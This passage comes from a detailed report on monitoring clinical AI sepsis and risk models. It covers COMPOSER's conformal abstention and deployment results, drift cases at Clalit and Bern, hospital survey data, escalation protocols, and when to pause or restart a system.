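Training sets α separately for each measurement. If α is 1, a fresh result has a weight of 1, a day-old result 0.54 and a three-day-old result 0.09. The model expresses each measurement as a distance from the average, so a small weight moves it towards the average, and a very high lactate from three days ago counts as nearly normal. This is reasonable because an old result is weak evidence about the patient's present state. But a patient who hasn't been tested recently can then appear healthy, which is one reason to check data quality before giving a score.

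The second part makes that check. A neural network condenses the patient's data into a short list of numbers, and the system compares the list with two sets of past examples, called conformal sets. One set comes from patients with sepsis and the other from patients without it. For each set, the system calculates a conformal p-value, which here is the share of examples in the set that are at least as unusual as the new patient. It rejects the patient only if both p-values are 0.05 or less. Here are three invented patients, with 1,000 examples in each set.

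| Patient | Septic examples at least as unusual | Non-septic examples at least as unusual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles past sepsis patients | 400 (p = 0.40) | 10 (p = 0.01) | Receives a score |
| Resembles past patients without sepsis | 20 (p = 0.02) | 600 (p = 0.60) | Receives a score |
| Resembles neither group | 30 (p = 0.03) | 40 (p = 0.04) | Indeterminate |

Two sets are better than one because sepsis is rare. With a single set made up mostly of patients without sepsis, the system might reject a typical sepsis case as too unusual and leave it unscored. For patients who pass, the third part, another neural network, estimates their risk. The system labels the rest "indeterminate" instead of giving them a score.

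The measure of strangeness can miss some unusual patients because it uses cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall magnitude. If every number in a patient's list were ten times as large, she would look just as familiar. A single wrong laboratory value usually changes the direction, so the check can still catch many errors.

The usual conformal guarantee does not hold for COMPOSER, because the developers selected the examples for both sets from the training records using limits on missing data and on the model's own errors. They tried various limits and kept those that scored best on a measure that penalises missed sepsis more than false alarms. An ordinary patient with few test results is therefore not exchangeable with the examples.

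This loses the guarantee but may make the label more useful. "Indeterminate" means roughly that a patient is unlike those for whom the model had adequate data and performed well, which is closer to what staff need to know than whether she is statistically unusual. However, no formula gives the expected rate of indeterminate results, so each hospital has to measure it.

### What the validation found

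The developers validated COMPOSER on 515,720 records from intensive care units and emergency departments at UC San Diego and Emory. These are described as patients in the paper's summary but as encounters in its methods section, so some people may appear more than once. The model was trained only on San Diego records, and nearly two thirds of the validation records came from Emory's emergency departments, so this was a serious test of whether the model works elsewhere. The area under the curve was between 0.925 and 0.953 in all six groups.

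The system produced a result every hour, and the developers calculated how many of these hourly results were indeterminate.

| | Hours not linked to sepsis | Hours linked to sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |
| All units, roughly | 20% | 8% |

In a 20-bed intensive care unit, about five patients would be indeterminate at any given time, and no hospital could call a senior doctor to each of them every hour. But most patients did not stay indeterminate. In a typical group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had all their sepsis-linked hours rejected.

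Indeterminate results are also linked to sepsis less often than scored ones. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 hourly results are linked to sepsis, close to the rate in several of the groups. About 194 of the other 970 would be indeterminate, but only two or three of the 30 would be. Sepsis would then be linked to 1.2% of indeterminate hours, compared with 3.4% of the hours that received a score. So for COMPOSER, telling staff that a withheld score "does not mean that sepsis is less likely" would not be strictly true. It would still be dangerous to encourage them to relax, because these averages come mostly from familiar diseases and missing data and do not apply to a patient with a new infection.

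The developers report 77% to 85% fewer false alarms with COMPOSER than with simpler models, but this figure needs some caution. For the ordinary neural network in Emory's intensive care units, they report a specificity of 67% and a positive predictive value of 23%. If about 3% of hours there were linked to sepsis, as in COMPOSER's results, a specificity of 67% would limit the positive predictive value to about 9%. The specificity and predictive value may have been counted in different ways. COMPOSER also treated old measurements differently from the ordinary network, so the reduction in false alarms does not measure the effect of abstention alone.

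About half of the remaining false alarms were for patients who had other serious problems within 72 hours, such as needing a ventilator, or who developed sepsis later than the system had predicted. A doctor might still have found it worthwhile to see those patients.

The developers tested the model over time on San Diego patients from August 2019 to February 2020, and its accuracy held up through those months of ordinary change. The test period ended just before the pandemic's first wave, so it doesn't show whether the indeterminate rate would have jumped in March.

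### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes what happened after UC San Diego Health switched on COMPOSER's alerts in two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. Doctors had first reviewed the system's output during a trial in shadow mode. Once the alerts were live, when a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had crossed the threshold, an alert showed the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

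The alerts were few, about 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a doctor for more than half of them and closed only 5.9% without an answer. These rates stayed steady for five months, so there was no obvious sign of alert fatigue.

The researchers compared 1,152 patients with sepsis after the launch with 5,065 from the preceding two years. Of the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends, which allowed for the season, COVID-19 and how ill the patients were, predicted 11.4%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) amounts to about 22 fewer deaths than predicted.

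More than half of that benefit comes from a statistical model's prediction of how many patients would have died without COMPOSER. Deaths in the earlier period averaged 10.3%, so the raw fall was only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The adjustment is sensible because the five months after the launch were mostly winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. But the result depends on the accuracy of the model's prediction.

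Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. The other was a highly specialised centre. Both departments improved at giving the recommended package of sepsis care. Overall, 53.4% of patients received it, compared with an expected 48.4%. The system could have reduced deaths at both hospitals, with an effect too small to detect at the specialised centre, or some other change at the safety-net hospital could explain the fall there.

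Earlier antibiotics could plausibly explain a benefit. For one typical patient, the researchers estimated 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse promised to notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours if she saw no sign of infection. But nurses presumably called doctors about patients who looked more obviously infected, and those patients would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

The study had no comparison group from the same months. The hospital had spent half a year preparing, with surveys, teaching sessions and feedback for nurses, any of which could have improved care on its own. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

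The study can't isolate the effect of abstention because the score, the indeterminate label, the alert and the training were introduced together and compared with care before any of them. The numbers are also too small to show its effect on deaths. If 1.1% of patients with sepsis were indeterminate throughout, as in the validation, that would be about 13 of the 1,152. Even if abstention had helped or harmed all 13, the overall death rate would have changed by at most about one percentage point.

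A better test would leave the alerts unchanged and vary only what happens to indeterminate patients. The hospital could request the missing tests for a randomly chosen half of them and give the other half usual care. Deaths would be too rare to compare, but the hospital could measure how soon patients in each group got a usable score or a diagnosis.

### What to do with an indeterminate patient

COMPOSER's developers wrote in 2021 that it was not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. In the published emergency department workflow, nurses see a message only when a score crosses the threshold, so they would apparently get none for either kind of patient. This prevents staff from misreading a deferral message, but it loses most of the benefit of knowing that the model made no prediction.

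The developers suggested dividing indeterminate cases by how much data is missing and by whether the score would have been high or low. This could lead to different actions, though their only example was ordering more laboratory tests. The table extends their idea and has not been tested.

| | Much data missing | Little data missing |
|---|---|---|
| Score would have been high | Order the missing tests now and examine the patient | Check for data errors, then have a doctor assess the patient without the score |
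| Score would have been low | Order the missing tests at the next routine round | Check for data errors, and review such cases together for a shared cause |

The bottom right cell is the least urgent for an individual patient but could matter most for the hospital, because people with complete records who fit neither conformal set are the most likely to have something new or to have had their samples tested on the same faulty analyser.

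The developers also proposed using the weekly or monthly indeterminate rate to trigger changes to the model under a plan agreed in advance. This is one of the few published proposals to treat a rising flag rate as a formal signal. A monthly figure would be too slow for an event like COVID-19, when the share of patients with Epic alerts more than doubled in three weeks. A weekly figure might be adequate if the hospital adjusts for the mix of units. Intensive care has a higher indeterminate rate than the emergency department, so a larger share of intensive care patients would raise the overall rate even if the model worked equally well in both units.

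When COMPOSER went live, the hospital adopted a somewhat different monitoring plan. A dashboard checks whether the median of each input stays within limits from the training data, and staff review sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. Poor results would trigger retraining, which had not been needed by the time the researchers reported. Their description of this monitoring does not mention the indeterminate rate. With about 110 sepsis cases every two weeks, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a modest decline would take several reviews to confirm.

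This evidence comes from emergency and intensive care. The developers had no data from ordinary wards and stated that the original model was not optimised for them. Ward staff measure vital signs and order blood tests less often, so the indeterminate rate could be much higher there. A hospital should therefore run the system in shadow mode on its wards before deciding what rate counts as unusual.

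### A new test kit and an old blood result

A live system can also receive unfamiliar data because the laboratory has changed. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care provider. Clalit used a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients with chronic illness would need hospital care in the coming year, so that nurses could contact them first. The model depended on the same kind of laboratory data as ward systems, though it was not one itself.

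One input was the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged tissue. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new LDH test kit throughout the organisation. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in the distribution of LDH values, which an investigation traced to the new kit.

The delay of a few months probably occurred because the model used each patient's most recent value, so anyone who had not been retested kept a result from the old kit. If patients had the test once a year on average, at random times, only about 22% would have a value from the new kit after three months, and 78% after 18 months. On a hospital ward, where patients have blood tests every few days, the same change would show up much faster.

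Failing to correct for the new kit would have done little harm. Noori and colleagues ran the model both ways. After 18 months without correction, the predicted risk would have moved by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than one point for about 1%. They call such errors potentially meaningful and note that a more influential input could have done more damage. But for most of Clalit's patients, a change of that size would hardly have affected their place in the queue. In the Toronto replay, accuracy fell much more after changes in other tests, so a hospital cannot assume that the next new kit will do as little harm.

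This is the clearest case here of live monitoring that detected a real change and led staff to its cause. But the laboratory had planned the switch and could have told the team responsible for the model months before the monitor signalled a change. Monitoring inputs is most valuable for changes that nobody announces.

The same paper describes a more worrying example from the intensive care unit of Bern's University Hospital, where a model called BEACON warned doctors of failing circulation or breathing. Noori and colleagues logged every prediction for 212 patients over 114 days. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, BEACON's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

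These patients were about to deteriorate, but their scores fell as their data aged. The model had partly learned that doctors order tests when they are worried, so it lowered the score when there was no recent test. A clinician watching the score fall could easily have concluded that the patient was improving. An earlier evaluation on stored records had found only a minor effect because the researchers had excluded the hours in which blood pressure or lactate was missing, which were the hours when the problem occurred.

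A low-confidence flag based on the age of the lactate result would address this failure without a sophisticated detector. The hospital introduced a similar rule for a different problem. It stopped sending doctors BEACON's alarms from the first hour after admission, having found that 16.5% of the system's alarms came in that hour, when data were scarce and doctors were already at the bedside.

Control charts can mislead in live use. In BEACON's log, a CUSUM chart of the difference in accuracy between men and women briefly crossed its warning limit in February 2026. Noori and colleagues attribute the signal to the small number of patients in each 18-day period.

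### Whether a model has revealed a new disease

A hospital would most like its monitoring to reveal a disease that nobody has recognised yet. Some evidence suggests that it could, but the main studies looked back at records after the outbreak was known.

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied 82,402 visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England. Their model, trained on visits from before the pandemic, predicted at triage, the initial sorting of patients by urgency, whether someone would be admitted to the hospital. In the first weeks of March 2020, the patients had already changed, but the model's area under the curve had not detectably fallen. During the first wave, it fell from 0.856 to 0.826.

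The researchers therefore tracked how the model used its inputs by calculating SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the inputs that produced it. For example, a patient's breathing rate might add 0.6 to her score, her age might add 0.3, and how she arrived at the hospital might subtract 0.1. Ignoring the minus sign, breathing rate accounts for 60% of the total. Averaging these shares every week shows whether the model has begun to rely on different information.

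The share for breathing rate peaked in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. It had also risen from December 2019, possibly because of influenza. A hospital might therefore use the measure to detect a wave of respiratory illness, but it did not distinguish a new virus from a familiar one. The share could also have risen because staff began recording vital signs for many more patients. Doctors were already looking for COVID-19 by March 2020, so the peak gave them no new information. Duckworth and colleagues claim only that the measure has the potential to identify emerging diseases, and they did not set an alarm threshold or count false alarms.

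A stronger result comes from five emergency departments in and around Pittsburgh. In *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses*, Aronis, Ye and colleagues (2024) built separate statistical models of influenza, three other respiratory infections and all remaining conditions. Software extracted up to 79 findings, such as cough or wheezing, from the departments' notes. Each day the system estimated how common each illness was and calculated how probable the day's findings would be if only those illnesses were present. A low probability suggested that some patients had something else.

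The system classed a day as unusual if at most 1% of the previous 60 days had fitted worse. One day in 60 is 1.7%, so a day met this threshold only if none of the previous 60 had fitted worse. If nothing changed, chance alone would produce such a day about once every two months.

Aronis and colleagues ran the system on records from June 2014 to May 2015. It marked 25 August as unusual, and then four more days in the week from 2 September. Isolated unusual days are expected, but four in a week are very unlikely by chance. Most of the patients who fitted the system's models worst had respiratory symptoms. The excess of wheezing and breathlessness, but not fever, matched enterovirus D68, which caused a national outbreak in those months. The system had no model for this virus. A conventional method based on daily counts signalled 14 days later.

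This is good evidence that the approach can work, with some reservations. The researchers inferred the virus from the symptoms and the date rather than confirming it in each patient. Doctors at the local children's hospital had also noticed an abrupt rise in severely ill children in late August and early September, so the system might have given them a few days' extra warning at most. The outbreak was also large, and the system would probably have missed a disease with two or three cases. In a further test, the researchers copied respiratory cases from September into the following March. The system signalled on the second day, after 152 extra patients had arrived, roughly one in ten of everyone seen.

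The approach has two advantages over a low-confidence flag. It uses doctors' written notes, which contain details that a sepsis model never receives. It also pools weak evidence from all patients, then lists the individuals who fit worst for a doctor to examine.

*AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care* describes a related system that groups unusual consultations without using diagnostic codes. The system identified a small cluster in February 2020, before the first confirmed COVID-19 case in the Netherlands, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar clusters were false alarms. *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing*, a 2026 review, found only three eligible papers on detecting emerging diseases from clinical text. One of them used more than 28 million emergency visits in New York City, far more than any single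 hospital could collect.

Laboratory tests can make the signal clearer, because a negative influenza test removes the most common familiar explanation for flu-like symptoms. *Global influenza surveillance systems to detect the spread of influenza-negative influenza-like illness* used public health data to look for patients who had these symptoms but tested negative for influenza, and found unusual rises in 16 of 28 countries in 2020. A hospital that sees a cluster of patients with poorly explained respiratory illness should therefore test them for the known viruses first, and send samples from those who test negative for further analysis.

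## Surveys and hospital protocols: who watches the system and who is called

A rise in flags helps patients only if someone at the hospital watches for it and knows whom to call. Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they monitor them after installation, but the surveys record little about what this monitoring involves.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

In 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals that had adopted machine learning monitored their AI after putting it into use, according to Huang's *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025), which analyses an American Hospital Association survey of hospital computing. About three quarters of hospitals had adopted machine learning. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites Huang's figure as a share of all US hospitals.

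ONC, the federal health IT office that funds the survey, gives a fuller breakdown in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 58% monitored all or most of their models and another 20% monitored some or a few. Huang's 58.1% is therefore almost certainly the share that monitored all or most. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports a lower figure from the same survey, but it also counts hospitals whose models were not built into the patient record. The last row of the table is calculated from its results.

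| Hospitals counted | Models monitored | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Those with predictive AI in the patient record | At least a few | 79% |
| Those with predictive AI in the patient record | All or most | 58% |
| Those with any predictive model | All or most | 53% |
| All hospitals, including those with no models | All or most | about 41% |

Conteh and colleagues also cite Huang for the claim that most of the hospitals that did monitor lacked continuous drift detection. The survey does not appear to support this, because the evaluation questions Huang describes covered accuracy, bias and monitoring after implementation.

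Another 18% of the hospitals using predictive AI answered "don't know" when asked about monitoring, and the remaining 3% or so said they monitored none of their models. The chief information officer usually answers the survey, so at the hospitals that answered "don't know", the results of any monitoring may not reach that officer.

In the 2024 survey, 51% of hospitals responded. Hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and outside a larger hospital group. The analysts gave extra weight to respondents of these types, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that skipped the survey because they had no monitoring to report.

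Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were also less likely to check their models' accuracy and bias on local patients. These hospitals tend to have the fewest patients, so monitoring charts would take longest to show a change there, even if the hospitals kept them. Everson and colleagues found that 33% of hospitals with predictive models did not check most of them for accuracy, for bias or after deployment. More than a quarter of that group already had generative AI in their patient records.

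### What a "yes" can conceal

The survey results do not distinguish yearly checks from daily ones, so a hospital can truthfully report monitoring that would take months to detect a new disease. Most of the institutions in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre recalled that nobody there had monitored anything about five years earlier, and that the early rule was to "just check it once a year". A physician at another large centre described putting a tool into use, then comparing its performance "at some time point down the road" with the published figures.

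A hospital may also monitor the wrong measure. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit organisation, describes a model that predicted which patients with heart failure would return to hospital. The model's area under the curve was above the usual standard, but when its oversight committee asked how often the high-risk warnings were right, it learned that most were wrong. IHI reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It recommends that they at least set a schedule, specify the measures, and define thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep using the tool.

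*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short news item published on a company website on 26 November 2026, makes a stronger claim. It reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI found none with a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. The item does not name the review, so readers cannot check which deployments it covered or what counted as formal oversight. The headline also goes further than the finding, because a hospital may have an arrangement that its published study leaves out. Even if the 12 were a random sample, finding none would be consistent with as many as a quarter of such studies reporting formal oversight.

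Five radiology societies warned in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that hospitals should expect a model's performance to decline even if the model does not change, and should set up continuing oversight. In 2026, Fang and colleagues wrote that most radiology AI in use still lacked robust monitoring.

Part of the difficulty is that few methods have been tested. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found that a third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. The one guideline it found offered limited advice on measures and statistics. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* still leaves the question of which measures should trigger action to future research.

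### Stanford's monitoring plans

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more definite arrangement at Stanford Health Care. Monitoring plans specify what staff measure for each AI system, when they review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do. The plans cover system integrity, performance and impact.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the Stanford paper, gives more details and is the source for the last two columns of the table. A hospital should check these second-hand details against the original paper before copying them.

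| Area | Question | Typical measures | Staff responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Is it running properly? | Uptime, delays, errors, broken data connections | Data and operations engineers |
| Performance | Are its outputs right? | Accuracy, positive predictive value, changes in the data | Data scientists and clinical computing specialists |
| Impact | Does it help patients and staff? | Use of the system, staff feedback, results | Analysts and the department that owns the system |

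According to the vendor OwnYourAI, Stanford has written plans for 12 systems. One estimates the risk of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of arteries, usually in the legs. Staff reviewed its impact and found that measures of the care process fell short of the plan's thresholds. The hospital changed the workflow, and more patients then had the recommended examinations. A team that monitored only the model's accuracy could have missed this problem. Another system uses a language model to identify inpatients who might benefit from hospice care. It passed its review after a pilot, and the hospital expanded its use. Censinet, another vendor, reports that Stanford staff track how often doctors accept or override alerts from a model that predicts which laboratory tests will be of little value.

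OwnYourAI also mentions an acceptance band of 75% to 125% for decisions on retraining or retiring a model. If this means a percentage of expected performance, it suits some measures better than others. The invented hospital's normal flag rate of 5% would have a band from 3.75% to 6.25%, so a lasting rise to 7% would fall outside it. A sensitivity of 60% would have a band from 45% to 75%, so a fall to 50% would be acceptable even though the model would miss a quarter more sepsis cases than before.

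The invented hospital could include its flag rate in a similar plan. A data scientist would check the control charts every morning and phone the system's clinical lead if the hospital-wide chart had crossed its threshold. The clinical lead would then decide whether to restrict the system.

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is expensive for hospitals with limited resources and hard to fit into organisations whose departments define success differently. Vanderbilt University designed dashboards with a page for each model and summaries that users can expand, but its *Human-Centered Design of an Artificial Intelligence Monitoring System* (2025) also notes that it is hard to support teams across a whole health system when a model shows signs of deteriorating. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends monitoring the same three areas as Stanford, with named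 staff, thresholds for escalation and the option of returning to an earlier version.

### Reviewing one patient's case

Charts of totals seldom show why a particular patient was harmed. To investigate such cases, *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the morbidity and mortality conference, where surgeons review a death or complication together, without assigning blame, to find out what they should change.

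The AI version covers near misses as well as harm, and has five steps. Someone detects the event, a clinician fills in a standard form, staff preserve the evidence, a mixed group reviews the case, and the hospital tracks the corrective actions, each of which has an owner and a deadline.

The form's 12 fields include what the system displayed, what a safe output would have been, what was wrong with the actual output, and what harm followed or could have followed. Frontline staff don't have to investigate the software. Specialists can later add the model version, the source of the data and the system's logs. If some of this is missing, the review continues and records the gap, which may itself need a corrective action. Staff have to save the evidence quickly because some monitoring platforms delete it. In the British X-ray study, the raw data disappeared after 30 days.

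Reviewers then classify the event in four parts. An invented case of delayed sepsis treatment might look like this.

| Part | Invented case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The laboratory replaced its lactate analyser, and the system began to flag ordinary patients |
| Mechanism | The screen showed a blank instead of a score, and the doctor took the blank for a low risk |
| Clinical pathway | The patient received antibiotics six hours late |
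| Corrective action | The IT lead replaces the blank with "not assessed" within a week; the laboratory manager announces future changes in advance |

This treats the new analyser and the misleading screen as separate problems. If the hospital fixed only the analyser, another patient could be harmed in the same way the next time something else caused flags.

There is little evidence yet that the method works. Mui and colleagues tried it on five illustrative outpatient cases about medication, such as an AI recommendation that overlooked an interaction between warfarin and an antibiotic. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors, who would have known the scheme well. The researchers say the method needs testing across hospitals and AI systems.

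### Three levels of escalation

None of these protocols sets out what each person should do when low-confidence flags increase. The procedure below combines the protocols with the evidence on flags. "In use" means a health-care provider has taken the step, "advised" means a published paper recommends it, and "inferred" means it is a suggestion based on the evidence. All the time limits, and the choice of person for most steps, are inferred, and each hospital would have to adapt them to its own staffing.

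| Level | Step | Person responsible | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Show "not assessed" with the reason | IT lead, who sets up the display | Immediate | Inferred |
| Patient | Continue usual care | Patient's nurse | No interruption | Inferred |
| Patient | Examine the patient and record a decision | Treating doctor | One hour if the nurse is worried, otherwise by the end of the shift | Advised |
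| Ward | Check data feeds and laboratory tests | Nurse in charge, with on-call IT and laboratory staff | Two hours | In use |
| Ward | Read the flagged charts together | Senior ward doctor | Same day | Inferred |
| Ward | Call infection control if patients share unexplained features | Senior ward doctor | As soon as anyone notices | Inferred |
| Hospital | Restrict the system, move it to shadow mode or pause it | Clinical lead or on-call deputy | Four hours, or at once if staff know the scores are wrong | In use |
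| Hospital | Inform the manufacturer | IT lead | Same day | Advised |
| Hospital | Inform the authorities | Patient-safety lead | As the law requires | Advised |

*Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* recommends that hospitals specify how clinicians escalate uncertain outputs and who is responsible for the decision. Displaying the reason for a low-confidence flag can help staff decide whom to call. If the reason is "no blood count in the last 24 hours", a nurse can take a sample. If it is "potassium result outside the possible range", the laboratory can repeat the test. If it is "readings unlike those of past patients", a doctor is needed. In every case, regular observations and any treatment already under way continue, because clinicians in the deferral experiment missed more treatments after the model withheld a score.

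Escalation reaches the ward level when a ward's own control chart signals, which could mean seven flags in a day for a 28-bed ward in the invented hospital. Staff check the data first because a broken connection or a new test kit can cause many flags at once and may be quick to find. Clalit, the Israeli provider, traced a shift in its blood results to a new kit in this way. The laboratory and the IT department should each keep a dated list of recent changes that the nurse in charge can ask for by phone.

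Meanwhile, the senior doctor reads the flagged charts together and looks for anything the patients share. Suppose four of the seven have an unusual liver result that one in ten patients on the ward would normally have. Chance would produce a match on that particular result only 0.3% of the time. But a doctor who checks 30 independent features, each equally common, would find at least one such match by chance about 8% of the time. This justifies phoning infection control, the team that investigates and contains infections in the hospital, but not announcing an outbreak. Staff who suspect a dangerous infection should phone at once, even if the chart has not signalled.

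Reviewers who read only flagged charts will miss the patients whom the system failed to flag. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI models that grade the output of other AI systems. Such a model can't refer failures that it does not recognise, so the paper recommends a random review of cases the model passed. The invented hospital could read five unflagged charts a day. If 150 charts in a month showed no problem, the true rate of problems among unflagged charts would probably be below 2%. Abou Mrad and colleagues also want the AI's verdict hidden from reviewers, so a doctor should assess each chart before learning whether the system flagged it.

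ONC found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI held more than one group accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter held four accountable. Several groups can share an evaluation, but a nurse working on a Saturday night needs a single number to call. IHI describes organisations that assign each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional as its owners. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner alongside an oversight committee, and makes the hospital responsible for the system even when the vendor supplies the updates. The clinical lead should be able to pause the system without anyone else's approval, and the committee can review the decision on the next working day.

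The manufacturer needs to know about a fault because it may also affect other hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* advises hospitals to report serious incidents to manufacturers and, where required, to the authorities. Some hospitals would first have to find out who the manufacturer is. In Huang's data, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

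### The time that reviews take

At a flag rate of 7%, the hypothetical hospital has 28 flags a day. If each review takes ten minutes, clinicians spend 4 hours 40 minutes a day on them. The ten minutes is an assumption, and the total changes in proportion to it.

| Flags a day | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (normal rate) | 1 h 40 min | 3 h 20 min | 6 h 40 min |
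| 28 (7%) | 2 h 20 min | 4 h 40 min | 9 h 20 min |
| 60 (15%) | 5 h | 10 h | 20 h |

Split among 14 wards, 4 hours 40 minutes of review comes to 20 minutes per ward, which most could probably manage. A single on-call doctor would spend more than half of an eight-hour shift on it. In the earlier example in which a new disease raised the rate to 7%, the system flagged about nine of the 11 patients who had it, so the total review time works out to roughly half an hour for each of those nine.

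Nurses could reduce the doctors' share. If half the flags came from missing or faulty data and a nurse could resolve each of those in three minutes, the total would fall to about three hours.

These figures count each patient once a day. With hourly scoring, as in COMPOSER, a ten-minute review of every indeterminate result in a 20-bed intensive care unit would take about 20 hours of clinician time a day. A hospital with such a system should ask for a review when a patient's flag first appears or its reason changes, rather than every hour.

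*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that having a human in the loop is not enough if clinicians lack the time to examine outputs or receive too many of them. A hospital should therefore decide beforehand how many reviews it can staff. Six hours a day allows 36 reviews, or a flag rate of 9%. Above that rate, some flagged patients will not be reviewed in time, which is a reason to escalate to the hospital level whatever is causing the flags.

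### Whether to pause

Published advice favours a graded response. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as options, depending on the risk. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, and temporary suspension when safety is threatened.

If staff can tell which patients are affected, such as those whose blood went through a new analyser, the hospital can hide those patients' scores and keep using the system for everyone else. If they cannot, shadow mode is usually better than switching the software off, because the hospital keeps collecting the scores it will need to judge when the model is safe to use again. Switching it off makes sense when the software itself is causing problems, for example by slowing down the patient record.

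Pausing a useful system also harms patients. The COMPOSER study estimated 1.9 fewer deaths per 100 patients with sepsis when its system was in use, although that figure is uncertain and may include the effect of staff training. The invented hospital has 2.4 patients with sepsis a day, or about 34 in two weeks. If its system were as effective as COMPOSER, a two-week pause would result in about 0.6 more deaths on average, with a range of 0.1 to 1.2 based on the study's margin of error.

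Whether a full pause is worse than leaving the system on depends on how many patients are affected and how badly. Suppose 10% of the patients with sepsis have a new disease that makes their scores misleading, and staff cannot identify them. Leaving the system on still helps the other 90%. A full pause would save lives overall only if the misleading scores caused more than 17 extra deaths per 100 affected patients. If half the patients were affected, it would save lives if the scores caused more than 1.9 extra deaths per 100 affected patients. Michigan's pause in 2020 was easier to justify because no one had shown that its system saved lives.

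Nobody will know these numbers in the first few hours. A reasonable default is to move the system to shadow mode for up to three days while doctors review about 50 recent alerts. On the same assumptions, the expected loss from doing this is about 0.14 lives, and it is lower for a system with no proven benefit. The hospital can reverse the change at any time.

During a pause, the screen should read "sepsis scoring paused" and the ward should return to its manual checks. Otherwise, nurses who are used to alerts might take the lack of them as a sign that nobody has sepsis.

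### Conditions for restarting

*High Time for Pathology AI* advises departments to investigate the cause before they retrain a model, and to revalidate it where necessary before they reactivate it. Each update should have a recorded version, a responsible person's approval and a plan for reversing it. For the invented hospital, suitable conditions would be these, with the numbers inferred:

- Staff have found the cause and fixed it, or can reliably exclude the affected patients.
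- Doctors have reviewed recent cases, including some from the group that led to the pause, and found the scores accurate enough to use.
- The flag rate has stayed near its baseline for two weeks in shadow mode. With 1,120 admissions, each counted once, the hospital can distinguish 5% from 7% fairly well.
- The wards have enough staff to review the expected number of flags.
- The clinical lead has approved the restart and written down which results would lead to another pause.

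If the patient population has changed permanently, the flag rate may never return to 5%. The hospital then has to test the model on the new patients and, if it works for them, set a new baseline.

Sensitivity takes the longest to confirm because the hospital needs about nine weeks to collect enough sepsis cases. If the system were as effective as COMPOSER appeared to be, waiting that long would result in about three more deaths. A hospital with good evidence that its system helps patients should therefore restart it once the quicker checks are complete, starting with one or two wards, and keep measuring sensitivity while the system is live. A hospital without such evidence can keep the system in shadow mode until all the results are in.

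## Regulation and the safety case: what must be shown before and after go-live

No general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom sets a flag rate at which a hospital must act, so the invented hospital has to choose and defend its own limit. The law imposes other duties, mostly on manufacturers, and regulators have also issued a good deal of non-binding advice.

| | Binding now | Advice, or not yet in force | Flag-rate threshold |
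|---|---|---|---|
| US | Quality rules for manufacturers; reports of deaths and serious injuries | Guidance on change control plans (final) and on AI device lifecycles (draft) | None |
| EU | Medical Device Regulation, including incident and trend reports | AI Act duties for medical devices, from August 2028 | None |
| UK | Monitoring rules for devices; safety standards for the NHS in England | The regulator's work on rules for AI | None |

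### Software outside the US device rules

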